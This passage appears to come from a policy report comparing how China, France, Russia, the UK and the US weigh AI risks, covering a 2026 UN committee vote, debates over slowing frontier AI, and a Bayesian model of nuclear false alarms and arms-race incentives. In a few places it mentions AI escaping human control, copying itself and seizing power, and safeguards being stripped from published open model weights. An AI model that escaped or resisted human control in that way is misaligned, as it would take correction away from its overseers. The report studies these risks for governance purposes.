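- Russia's deputy representative said that reducing the risks meant, first of all, ensuring human control of AI. But each state should decide on those controls for itself, and any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus.

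France also argued that AI was a proper subject for the Council because it made dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. France had played down catastrophic risk at its own summit in 2025, but 19 months later it was asking the Council to discuss that risk. The growing number of real incidents is the most obvious explanation for the change, though France also gains influence by leading a cause that the United States has rejected.

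No government has published a ranking, so the following order is a judgement about emphasis, based on the signatures, institutions, rules and speeches.

| State | Risk it emphasises most | Also prominent |
|---|---|---|
| China | Instability and misuse at home, exclusion from technology abroad | Loss of control |
| France | Dependence on foreign technology | Misuse and loss of control, more strongly since 2026 |
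| Russia | Dependence on foreign technology | Being left behind |
| United Kingdom | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons | Loss of control |
| United States | Being overtaken by China | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons |

Job losses come first for none of them, although many voters care more about work than about runaway AI.

### The American argument about pace

The executive branch's position is not the only one in the United States. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and in November he proposed a law to bring it about in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, the government could block risky training, and developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory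 capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, meaning that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

Trump has continued to describe AI as a competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argues that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and the winner might be unable to control what it had built.

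A supporter of Trump's policy could answer that slowing down alone would leave the last two dangers in place and make the first more likely. That argument depends on whether China is racing too. Rendall and his co-authors think that China "does not yet appear bent on" racing to superintelligence. But Chinese companies could change course quickly if they had enough chips.

The other governments reacted in line with their existing positions. Barrot's principle that control should keep up with capability is close to Amodei's, although France has not proposed a mandatory delay. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. On 15 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China took AI's risks seriously and repeated its preference for the UN. The state-run Global Times reported Chinese experts'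 complaints that an American "race mind-set" was hindering cooperation. Russia maintains that each state should choose its own controls, which leaves no role for an international limit on the pace of AI development.

### The November 2026 vote

In late November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. The 79 states that voted for it make up only about two-fifths of UN members. The Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

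The draft supports two bodies that the Assembly had already created, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, it affirms the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI and calls for technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity and stronger "digital sovereignty". It includes a commitment to human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft.

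Press accounts give the totals and the main speeches but no full roll call, so some of the five votes are inferences.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | In favour, as sponsor | Countries should build their digital future without a few states and companies dictating to them |
| United States | Against, judging by its speech | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
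| United Kingdom | Against, judging by its speech | The text had no consensus |
| France | Probably against, with the EU | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process |
| China | Not reported | None reported; it was not a co-sponsor |

The American complaint was probably about open-source software, because Russia said that other delegations had objected to the draft's emphasis on it. The United States encourages such software in its own Action Plan, so it seems to have objected to a UN text that promoted one approach.

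Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative, accused Western states of using pretexts. He said they really objected to help for developing countries and to concern about technology being concentrated in a few hands. He also said that Russia had removed the most problematic passages during the negotiations. Still, some of the procedural complaints look genuine. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural, and Mexico, which voted in favour, still asked the committee to respect the two bodies' existing mandates. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take part in the next Global Dialogue, even though the draft was meant to help them.

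### Does Russia mainly fear Western dominance?

Commentators often claim that Russia sees Western dominance as the main risk of AI, and many statements by Russian officials support this. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin complained that Western AI systems ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and called a foreign monopoly on AI in Russia unacceptable. The state outlet Sputnik titled its report of the 2026 vote *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). An October headline on the same site reported a deputy foreign minister's concern that the United States was renaming AI "super intelligence". None of the published summaries of the Russian draft mentions loss of control.

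The draft is weaker evidence than it seems, because an economic committee is better suited to discussing technology transfer than runaway AI. Two months earlier, Russia had put human control first at the Security Council. Putin also told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024 that states would need an international agreement on AI, like those on nuclear weapons, once they recognised the danger of its uncontrolled development.

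Russia's national AI strategy also describes shortages of computing power and skilled people, and sanctions that limit access to foreign hardware. These concerns have more to do with Russia's weakness in AI than with the cultural influence of American chatbots.

The claim therefore describes Russian diplomacy reasonably well but is too narrow to describe Russian perceptions. It also depends on the assumption that dominance and loss of control are separate worries. Russia does not build frontier models, so a runaway system would most likely come from an American or Chinese company that Russia cannot inspect or restrain. A Russian official could fear both dangers and blame the same foreign companies for them.

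### Does China mean what it writes about safety?

One argument that China's safety language is mostly diplomacy is that it serves China's interests. A country that is behind in AI gains time if the leader slows down, and China can present itself to developing countries as responsible while the United States rejects global governance. The timing also fits this argument, since the third framework came out nine days before the Security Council meeting and the foreign ministry's statement followed a day later. China also did not join the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which would have linked it to a more specific promise on loss of control.

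But China published its frameworks for Chinese companies and regulators as well as for foreigners, and it warned in 2024, when the subject drew less attention, that machines could seize control. The Chinese Communist Party wants to control information, so it has its own reasons to dislike a technology it might not be able to control. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration when it could have refused.

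Translation makes the evidence harder to interpret. China's foreign ministry wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", but in Chinese technology policy "controllable" has often meant that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, or that the state can supervise a product. An official who uses the word may be thinking of imported chips or banned speech rather than a model that copies itself.

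China's support for open models is better evidence of how much it fears loss of control than the language it uses about AI risk. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A government that feared loss of control above everything else would hesitate to encourage this, yet Zhang reports that experts describe China as committed to open-source AI. Chinese officials could reply that their published models are not yet capable enough to be that dangerous.

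Based on the available evidence, Beijing's concern about losing control of AI is probably real but less important to it than growth and independence from American technology. The most persuasive evidence of concern would be regulators delaying a profitable Chinese model because it might escape control, but no such case is publicly known.

### Compared with their views of military AI

The United States and Russia each take much the same position on civilian AI as on military AI. In both fields, the United States objects to multilateral rules, and Russia wants each state to define human control for itself.

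France and Britain are less consistent. They want AI companies to accept independent evaluators, publish test results and report serious incidents, but they voted against the UN resolution that asked for some openness about nuclear command. This may be because openness about nuclear command would expose their own secrets, while openness about frontier models falls mainly on private companies, most of them American. Their vote does not necessarily mean they think military AI is safer.

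China is more specific about the loss of control of civilian AI than of weapons. Its regulators' framework discusses machines that copy themselves and seize power, whereas its arms control white paper refers only to preventing "unauthorized actions" by weapons. The framework's writers work on technical standards and the internet, and may have little say over the armed forces.

Civilian AI could still affect nuclear forces without being built into them. A familiar fear is that submarines and mobile missiles could become vulnerable to attack. Rendall and his co-authors extend this fear to superintelligence, which a state might expect its rival to gain first.

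## Why the five differ: doctrine, trust and risk tolerance

All five governments have reason to fear a false alarm, a missed attack and a rival that can find their hidden weapons, but they do not fear them equally. Simple arithmetic about alarms shows how a state's weapons, distrust of rivals and tolerance for risk could each produce these differences. Votes, texts and weapons programmes then provide evidence for testing these explanations against others, such as secrecy or a change of government.

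### The arithmetic of an alarm

Suppose a warning system reports that nuclear missiles are on the way. The chance that the report is true depends on three quantities, all for the same short period, such as one day:

- *p* is the chance of an attack, as judged before the alarm.
- *h* is the detection rate, the chance that the system raises an alarm if an attack is real.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

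Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

odds that the attack is real = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *h*/*f*

Odds of 1 mean the alarm is as likely to be true as false, and odds of 52 mean 52 true alarms for every false one.

The leader also has to weigh two possible mistakes. One is launching on a false alarm, which would kill huge numbers of people and probably bring real retaliation. Let *C* be that harm. The other is waiting when the attack is real. Let *L* be what the state loses by not firing before the warheads land, mainly its own weapons and the people who command them. *L* excludes the damage the warheads would do in any case.

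The expected loss from launching is *C* times the chance that the alarm is false, and the expected loss from waiting is *L* times the chance that it is true. Launching before impact therefore looks worthwhile only if the odds that the alarm is true exceed *C*/*L*. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe apply essentially the same test to attack warnings in general in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*.

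The table uses invented numbers. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks (*h* = 0.99) and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand (*f* = 0.001). One state keeps its weapons in vulnerable silos, so it could lose a great deal by waiting, and its *C*/*L* is 10. Another has submarines safely at sea, and its *C*/*L* is 100.

| Chance of attack before the alarm (*p*) | Odds that the alarm is true | Chance that it is true | State with silos | State with submarines |
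|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9% | Waits | Waits |
| 0.001 | 1 | 50% | Waits | Waits |
| 0.05 | 52 | 98% | Launches | Waits |

The state with silos launches once *p* passes about 1 per cent, and the state with submarines only once it passes about 9 per cent. If the same alarm from the same equipment puts *p* between those thresholds, the first state launches and the second waits, even though both leaders have read the evidence correctly and care equally about killing people by mistake.

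The actual rate of false alarms depends on what counts as an alarm. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American procedure as a series of conferences. When one type of sensor picks up a signal, officers confer and investigate. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm it, they call a more serious conference, and only a high-confidence warning goes to the president. From 1977 to 1983, false signals led to between 43 and 255 of the lowest-level conferences a year. They led to two of the more serious conferences a year in three of those years and none in the other four, an average of about one every 400 days.

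### What moves the numbers

Doctrine and force structure mostly set *L*. A government that plans to retaliate after an attack, and has submarines that would survive one, loses little by waiting. Saltini notes that French planning even allows for the armed forces to operate without AI in an extreme situation. Russia has more to lose if its command system fails, and Saltini expects it to care especially about keeping that system working after an attack. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership was dead, lowered *L* in the same way that surviving submarines do. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites former Soviet officers who said Perimeter was meant to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire early, which would explain why Moscow did not tell the Americans about it.

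Distrust raises *p*, because a leader who believes that a rival is looking for a chance to strike will find the same alarm more convincing. The KGB once gave part of this judgement to VRYAN, a computer program developed to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that matched what their leaders already believed, so the program's results made the leaders more afraid. Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that the leaders, many of them engineers, may have trusted the results more because they came as numbers. In 1983 Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for fear that it was cover for a real attack.

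Risk tolerance is the weight a leader gives to *C*. Two leaders might agree on the odds and on how many missiles they would lose by waiting, yet disagree about how bad it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake.

A rival's AI can raise *L*. If new software could find most of the second state's submarines, and that raised *L* tenfold, the state's *C*/*L* would fall from 100 to 10. It would then launch at odds of 52, even though its warning system had not changed. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures that protect such forces. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a groundless fear could also make a state quick to launch, because its leader acts on what he believes *L* to be.

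Better AI in a state's own warning system reduces the danger only if leaders do not respond by relying on it more. Suppose it cuts false alarms to a tenth, so that *f* is 0.0001. With *p* at 0.05, the odds that an alarm is true rise from 52 to about 520. The state with submarines, which used to wait out every alarm, would now launch. It would have fewer false alarms than before, but each one could start a war because the state would no longer wait.

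Horowitz and colleagues also predict that when governments design such systems, a state confident that it can retaliate will have less reason to accept risky automation, because it can tolerate a missed attack. They describe states with insecure forces as more accepting of risk. In the terms used here, those states may dislike risk just as much but have a larger *L*.

### What the model leaves out

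Real leaders have more than two options. They can move to a shelter, disperse mobile missiles, send up bombers and recall them later, telephone the rival, or wait a few minutes for radar to confirm a satellite report. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) sets out a more realistic model, in which an analyst repeatedly chooses between issuing an alert and waiting for more information as the crisis develops. If the next reading is likely to resolve the uncertainty, waiting for it is very valuable even when the present odds favour launching.

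How long a leader can wait depends on geography. Barrett and his co-authors estimate that a leader has up to half an hour if a land-based missile is fired from another continent, but almost no time if a submarine fires one from close to the coast. Su and colleagues report that after India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. China, Russia and the United States usually have longer.

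Another weakness is that *p* is a guess. No nuclear power has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so there is no record from which to calculate it. Standley and colleagues used two centuries of wars to estimate that NATO as a whole has about a 9 per cent chance of being the target of an interstate war in any year. But this estimate covers wars of every size and is probably a poor guide to the chance of a nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford study of American warning systems, describes probabilities based on so little evidence as "fuzzy" and raises the question of how far to rely on them when a mistake could mean nuclear war.

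Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the 1983 false alarm, later put the odds of a real attack at 50–50, although the computer had reported the highest level of confidence. The hypothetical warning system in the table gives the same odds when *p* is one in a thousand, though Petrov had no such figure.

The false-alarm rate can also change in a crisis. Barrett and his co-authors assume that Russia and the United States require two types of sensor to agree in calm times but might act on one when tension is high. Analysts disagree about the actual practice. If relying on one sensor raises *f* tenfold, to 0.01, then at a *p* of 0.05 the odds are only about 5, and even the state with silos should wait. A leader who still assumed the peacetime *f* would think the odds were 52 and launch.

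Any estimate of the total danger has to span a wide range because so many of the inputs are uncertain. Barrett and his co-authors put the yearly chance of a mistaken Russian or American launch between 0.02 and 7 per cent. Crises accounted for about half of their average estimate, even though they assumed a crisis would occur only about once in 50 years and last less than a month.

The model is useful for distinguishing disagreements that look alike from outside, though not for predicting what a president would do. Two governments might take opposite views of AI in early warning because they disagree about the technology (*h* and *f*), about the rival (*p*), or about what they stand to lose (*C* and *L*).

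### The security dilemma

The model treats *p* and *L* as fixed, but in a security dilemma each state's precautions change *p* and *L* for its rival. Both states can end up less secure even though neither wanted a conflict.

China and the United States could plausibly escalate through steps that each government sees as defensive. The United States develops AI to find mobile missile launchers, perhaps with North Korea's in mind. Chinese planners see that their own launchers are at risk, so their *L* rises. They load more silos and speed up their warning system. American planners now see a larger force that could fire within minutes, so they raise their estimate of *p* in a crisis and have a new reason to improve their search for launchers.

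AI makes the problem worse because outsiders can see so little of it. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo, but it cannot show whether a program checks for false alarms or picks targets. Zatsepina argues that rivals may therefore assume the worst about what a system does and where it is used. Rendall and his co-authors add that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead, and both could come to believe that they would win a war.

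*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a small table to show the incentives behind a view it rejects, which is that countries should race to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The numbers in the table show only which results a state prefers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not help, because a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

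Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this view leaves out much of the danger of racing, including loss of control and preventive war, and overstates the benefit of winning. They also object that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races. Their argument is about very advanced AI, but the same table can describe the automation of nuclear warning, and a small change to it makes trust matter a great deal. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2.5, because it ends a useful relationship. A state then does best by doing whatever its rival does. With the other numbers unchanged, it should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too.

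Most diplomacy on military AI assumes something like this second case. If governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, confidence-building talks would be pointless unless they also changed what each side gained by racing.

### Why a promise changes so little

Promises about software are very hard to check, so they may do little to build trust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is holding back, and the rival then promises to do so. A restrained rival would certainly make the promise, but a racing one would make it nine times out of ten, because it loses nothing by doing so. The promise raises the government's confidence only from 50 to about 53 per cent, far short of the 80 per cent it needs.

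Suppose instead that inspectors come too, and that a cheat would pass only one time in ten. Confidence rises to about 92 per cent, and holding back makes sense. The promise is worded the same way in both cases, which is a reason to discount a promise of human control even from a government that means it.

Horowitz and his co-authors point out that threats are also hard to verify. In a game of chicken, tearing out the steering wheel is useless if the other driver cannot see it happen. A state would similarly struggle to prove that it had automated its launch system, just as it would struggle to prove that it had not.

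Some promises about a system's surroundings are easier to check than promises about its code. Barrett and his co-authors looked at keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coast, which would give leaders more time to resolve an alarm. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent if one country did this and the other believed it, and to 0.3 per cent if both did. They think the two navies could exchange information on the submarines' positions and verify some of it. Such an arrangement would reduce the danger of bad warning software without anyone inspecting the software, but navies guard their submarines' positions closely and would be reluctant to agree.

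### Testing the explanations

The model includes doctrine, distrust and risk tolerance, but an explanation also has to fit what the five states have done. The table adds five other factors that the model leaves out.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and forces | Chinese engineers' concern with missed attacks | States with very different forces voted alike on nuclear command |
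| Distrust | Agreements stop where checking becomes impossible | Rivals that distrust each other fear different errors |
| Risk tolerance | Russia continued with a nuclear-powered missile after a fatal accident | Hard to tell apart from vulnerability |
| Technological position | Chinese and Russian complaints about exclusion and dominance | The United States changed its vote while still in the lead |
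| Alliances | Identical Western wording on nuclear control | France and Britain part from Washington on other AI texts |
| Civil-military relations | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | No visible link to nuclear automation |
| Secrecy | No nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23 | China is more secretive than the United States but only abstained |
| Change of government | The American reversal on military AI at the UN | Washington kept its promise on nuclear weapons |

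### Doctrine and the fear of missed attacks

The strongest case for doctrine as an explanation is the Chinese worry about missing an attack. A small force that waits to be attacked depends heavily on noticing the attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior probability of an attack, *p*, is 0.05 and the warning system is silent. If the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, the chance that one is under way unnoticed is about one in 1,900. If it detects half of them, the chance is about one in 39. Engineers with an immature warning network therefore have good reason to work on the detection rate, *h*, first.

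Americans have had less reason to, because their submarines would survive a surprise attack, which they also seem to think unlikely. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, criticizes the American nuclear forces for expecting a slow build-up to war and neglecting the possibility of a sudden first strike. Horowitz and his co-authors find that Chinese officials do worry about such a strike. But they take this mainly from Saalman's 2018 article on Chinese engineering papers, so the two works do not independently confirm each other.

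Nuclear forces explain more of the difference than the pledge of no first use does. China has left its pledge unchanged while loading missiles into silos and building satellites that could support a launch on warning. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Rocket Force, as saying in 2020 that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". India also has a no-first-use pledge, and some analysts think it too is preparing to launch on warning. Both countries worry about survival, and a written pledge does not remove that worry.

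Doctrine is a much worse explanation for the votes on resolution 80/23, in which the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted no. If different needs for speed had decided the vote, Russia, which has hundreds of land-based missiles, should have split from France and the United Kingdom, which rely mostly on submarines. The resolution also would not have changed any quantity in the model, since it neither banned AI from early warning nor limited how quickly a state could fire.

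### Secrecy and alliances

That vote fits a simpler pattern, as none of the nine states with nuclear weapons supported the resolution. Israel and North Korea joined the four permanent members that voted no, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The nine differ in many ways, but each has a nuclear command system and does not want outsiders to scrutinize it.

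Secrecy also explains why France and Britain supported a UN discussion of military AI in general but opposed one about nuclear command. But it does not explain the whole vote. The Assembly asked states to share information only voluntarily and without harming their security, so a government with secrets risked little by voting yes. And if the most secretive states had the most to fear, China should have voted no and the United States might have abstained. Secrecy probably explains why none of the nine voted yes, while the choice between voting no and abstaining depended on other things, such as China's wish for good relations with the non-nuclear majority.

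Alliances partly explain the five's positions on AI. France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote their promise of human control together and explained their no vote in a single speech. Three governments that judged AI separately would be unlikely to choose the same phrase about "informing and executing" decisions.

But the alliance is most united on nuclear weapons. NATO's other members abstained on resolution 80/23, so membership did not oblige anyone to vote no. France and Britain endorsed the declaration on military AI at A Coruña in February 2026 and the Paris Declaration on advanced AI in November, and the United States endorsed neither. The three share a habit of defending nuclear deterrence together at the UN, but they differ more on AI itself than their nuclear statements suggest.

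### What a change of government can and cannot explain

The American reversal on military AI is the closest thing in the record to an experiment. Klare reported that the United States voted for a general resolution on the subject in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Its weapons, rivals, allies and lead in technology stayed much the same over those twelve months, so none of these could have caused the change by itself. The obvious cause is the new administration's dislike of international rules.

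Technological position does not seem to decide a state's view of AI risk. A state that is ahead has reason to resist limits, and one that is behind has reason to ask for them. China, which is behind, does want countries to agree not to use AI-enabled weapons against one another's strategic forces. But the United States was ahead under President Biden too, when it was writing rules for military AI and collecting signatures for them. Russia is further behind than China and resists outside limits almost as firmly as the Trump administration. Being behind seems to affect what a government complains about more than whether it accepts rules.

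A change of government explains less of the US position on nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop, which had survived because the armed forces, Congress and presidents of both parties had supported some version of it. Nobody can say how a Biden administration would have voted on resolution 80/23, since the General Assembly had never voted on the subject before.

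A new government does not always bring a new policy. Britain's governing party changed in July 2024, but Britain endorsed the summit texts on military AI both before and after. American policy changed because the incoming president had strong views on the matter.

### Soldiers, companies and rulers

Relations between civilians and the military could affect AI risk partly through who controls the weapons. Horowitz and his colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could run them. On this reasoning, China and Russia would be likely to automate more than the three Western states.

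There is no public evidence that either has done it. The best-known case suggests the opposite, because Perimeter would have given the power to launch to a few junior officers, whom a nervous ruler would not choose. But this is weak evidence, since Perimeter would have done so only in a war that had already killed or cut off the leadership. Rulers who fear their own officers may also distrust the engineers who would write the software.

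The five also differ in who builds the technology. American companies can hold out for limits in a contract, as Anthropic did, while Chinese and Russian developers work much closer to the state. Saltini adds that sanctions and the loss of skilled people also hold back commercial AI in Russia. These arrangements affect how quickly a state can adopt AI and whether outsiders hear about disagreements. The Anthropic dispute became public because American companies can sue, which a Chinese engineer with the same doubts could not do. There is much less reason to think that these arrangements determine which dangers a government fears.

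### Can distrust and risk tolerance be told apart?

Distrust appears throughout the record, which limits how much it can explain. The United States and China suspect each other about equally, but Chinese engineers worry more about missed attacks and American analysts worry more about false alarms. Distrust can explain that difference only in combination with something the two countries do not share, such as the vulnerability of Chinese missiles.

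Distrust better explains where agreement stops. Presidents Biden and Xi could say in 2024 that people should decide on nuclear use because neither had to believe anything new about the other. Agreeing on how software may inform that decision would have required each side to rely on something it could not see. Similarly, Russia and the three Western states have all promised human control, but they did so separately and have no joint text. Distrust cannot explain the votes against resolution 80/23, however, since Russia and the United States have little trust in each other and both voted no.

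Risk tolerance is the hardest of the explanations to test, and commentators often argue for it in a circle. They infer that a government tolerates risk because it deployed a risky system, then use that tolerance to explain the deployment. This reasoning fails because, in the model, a leader's choice depends on the ratio *C*/*L*, and many pairs of values give the same ratio. A state with a *C* of 1,000 and an *L* of 100 will behave exactly like one with a *C* of 100 and an *L* of 10, even though the first is more afraid of a mistaken launch and much more vulnerable. A higher *p* can also produce the same behaviour as a lower *C*.

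Outside nuclear warning, Russia's persistence with its reactor-powered missile and US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view of testing as a barrier suggest some willingness to accept technical danger for a military gain. Neither case shows how either state weighs the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch, because a government may take risks with an office chatbot and still be very careful with a launch order, as the Pentagon seems to be.

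A better test would be a case in which only a country's vulnerability changed. If China had submarines that it trusted to survive an attack, waiting would be less dangerous, and a government that had adopted fast warning only out of fear for its missiles should be willing to slow down. If it still kept its missiles ready to fire within minutes, low concern about false alarms or military habit would become a more convincing explanation. Britain and France already have such submarines and can wait, so their patience is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept without them.
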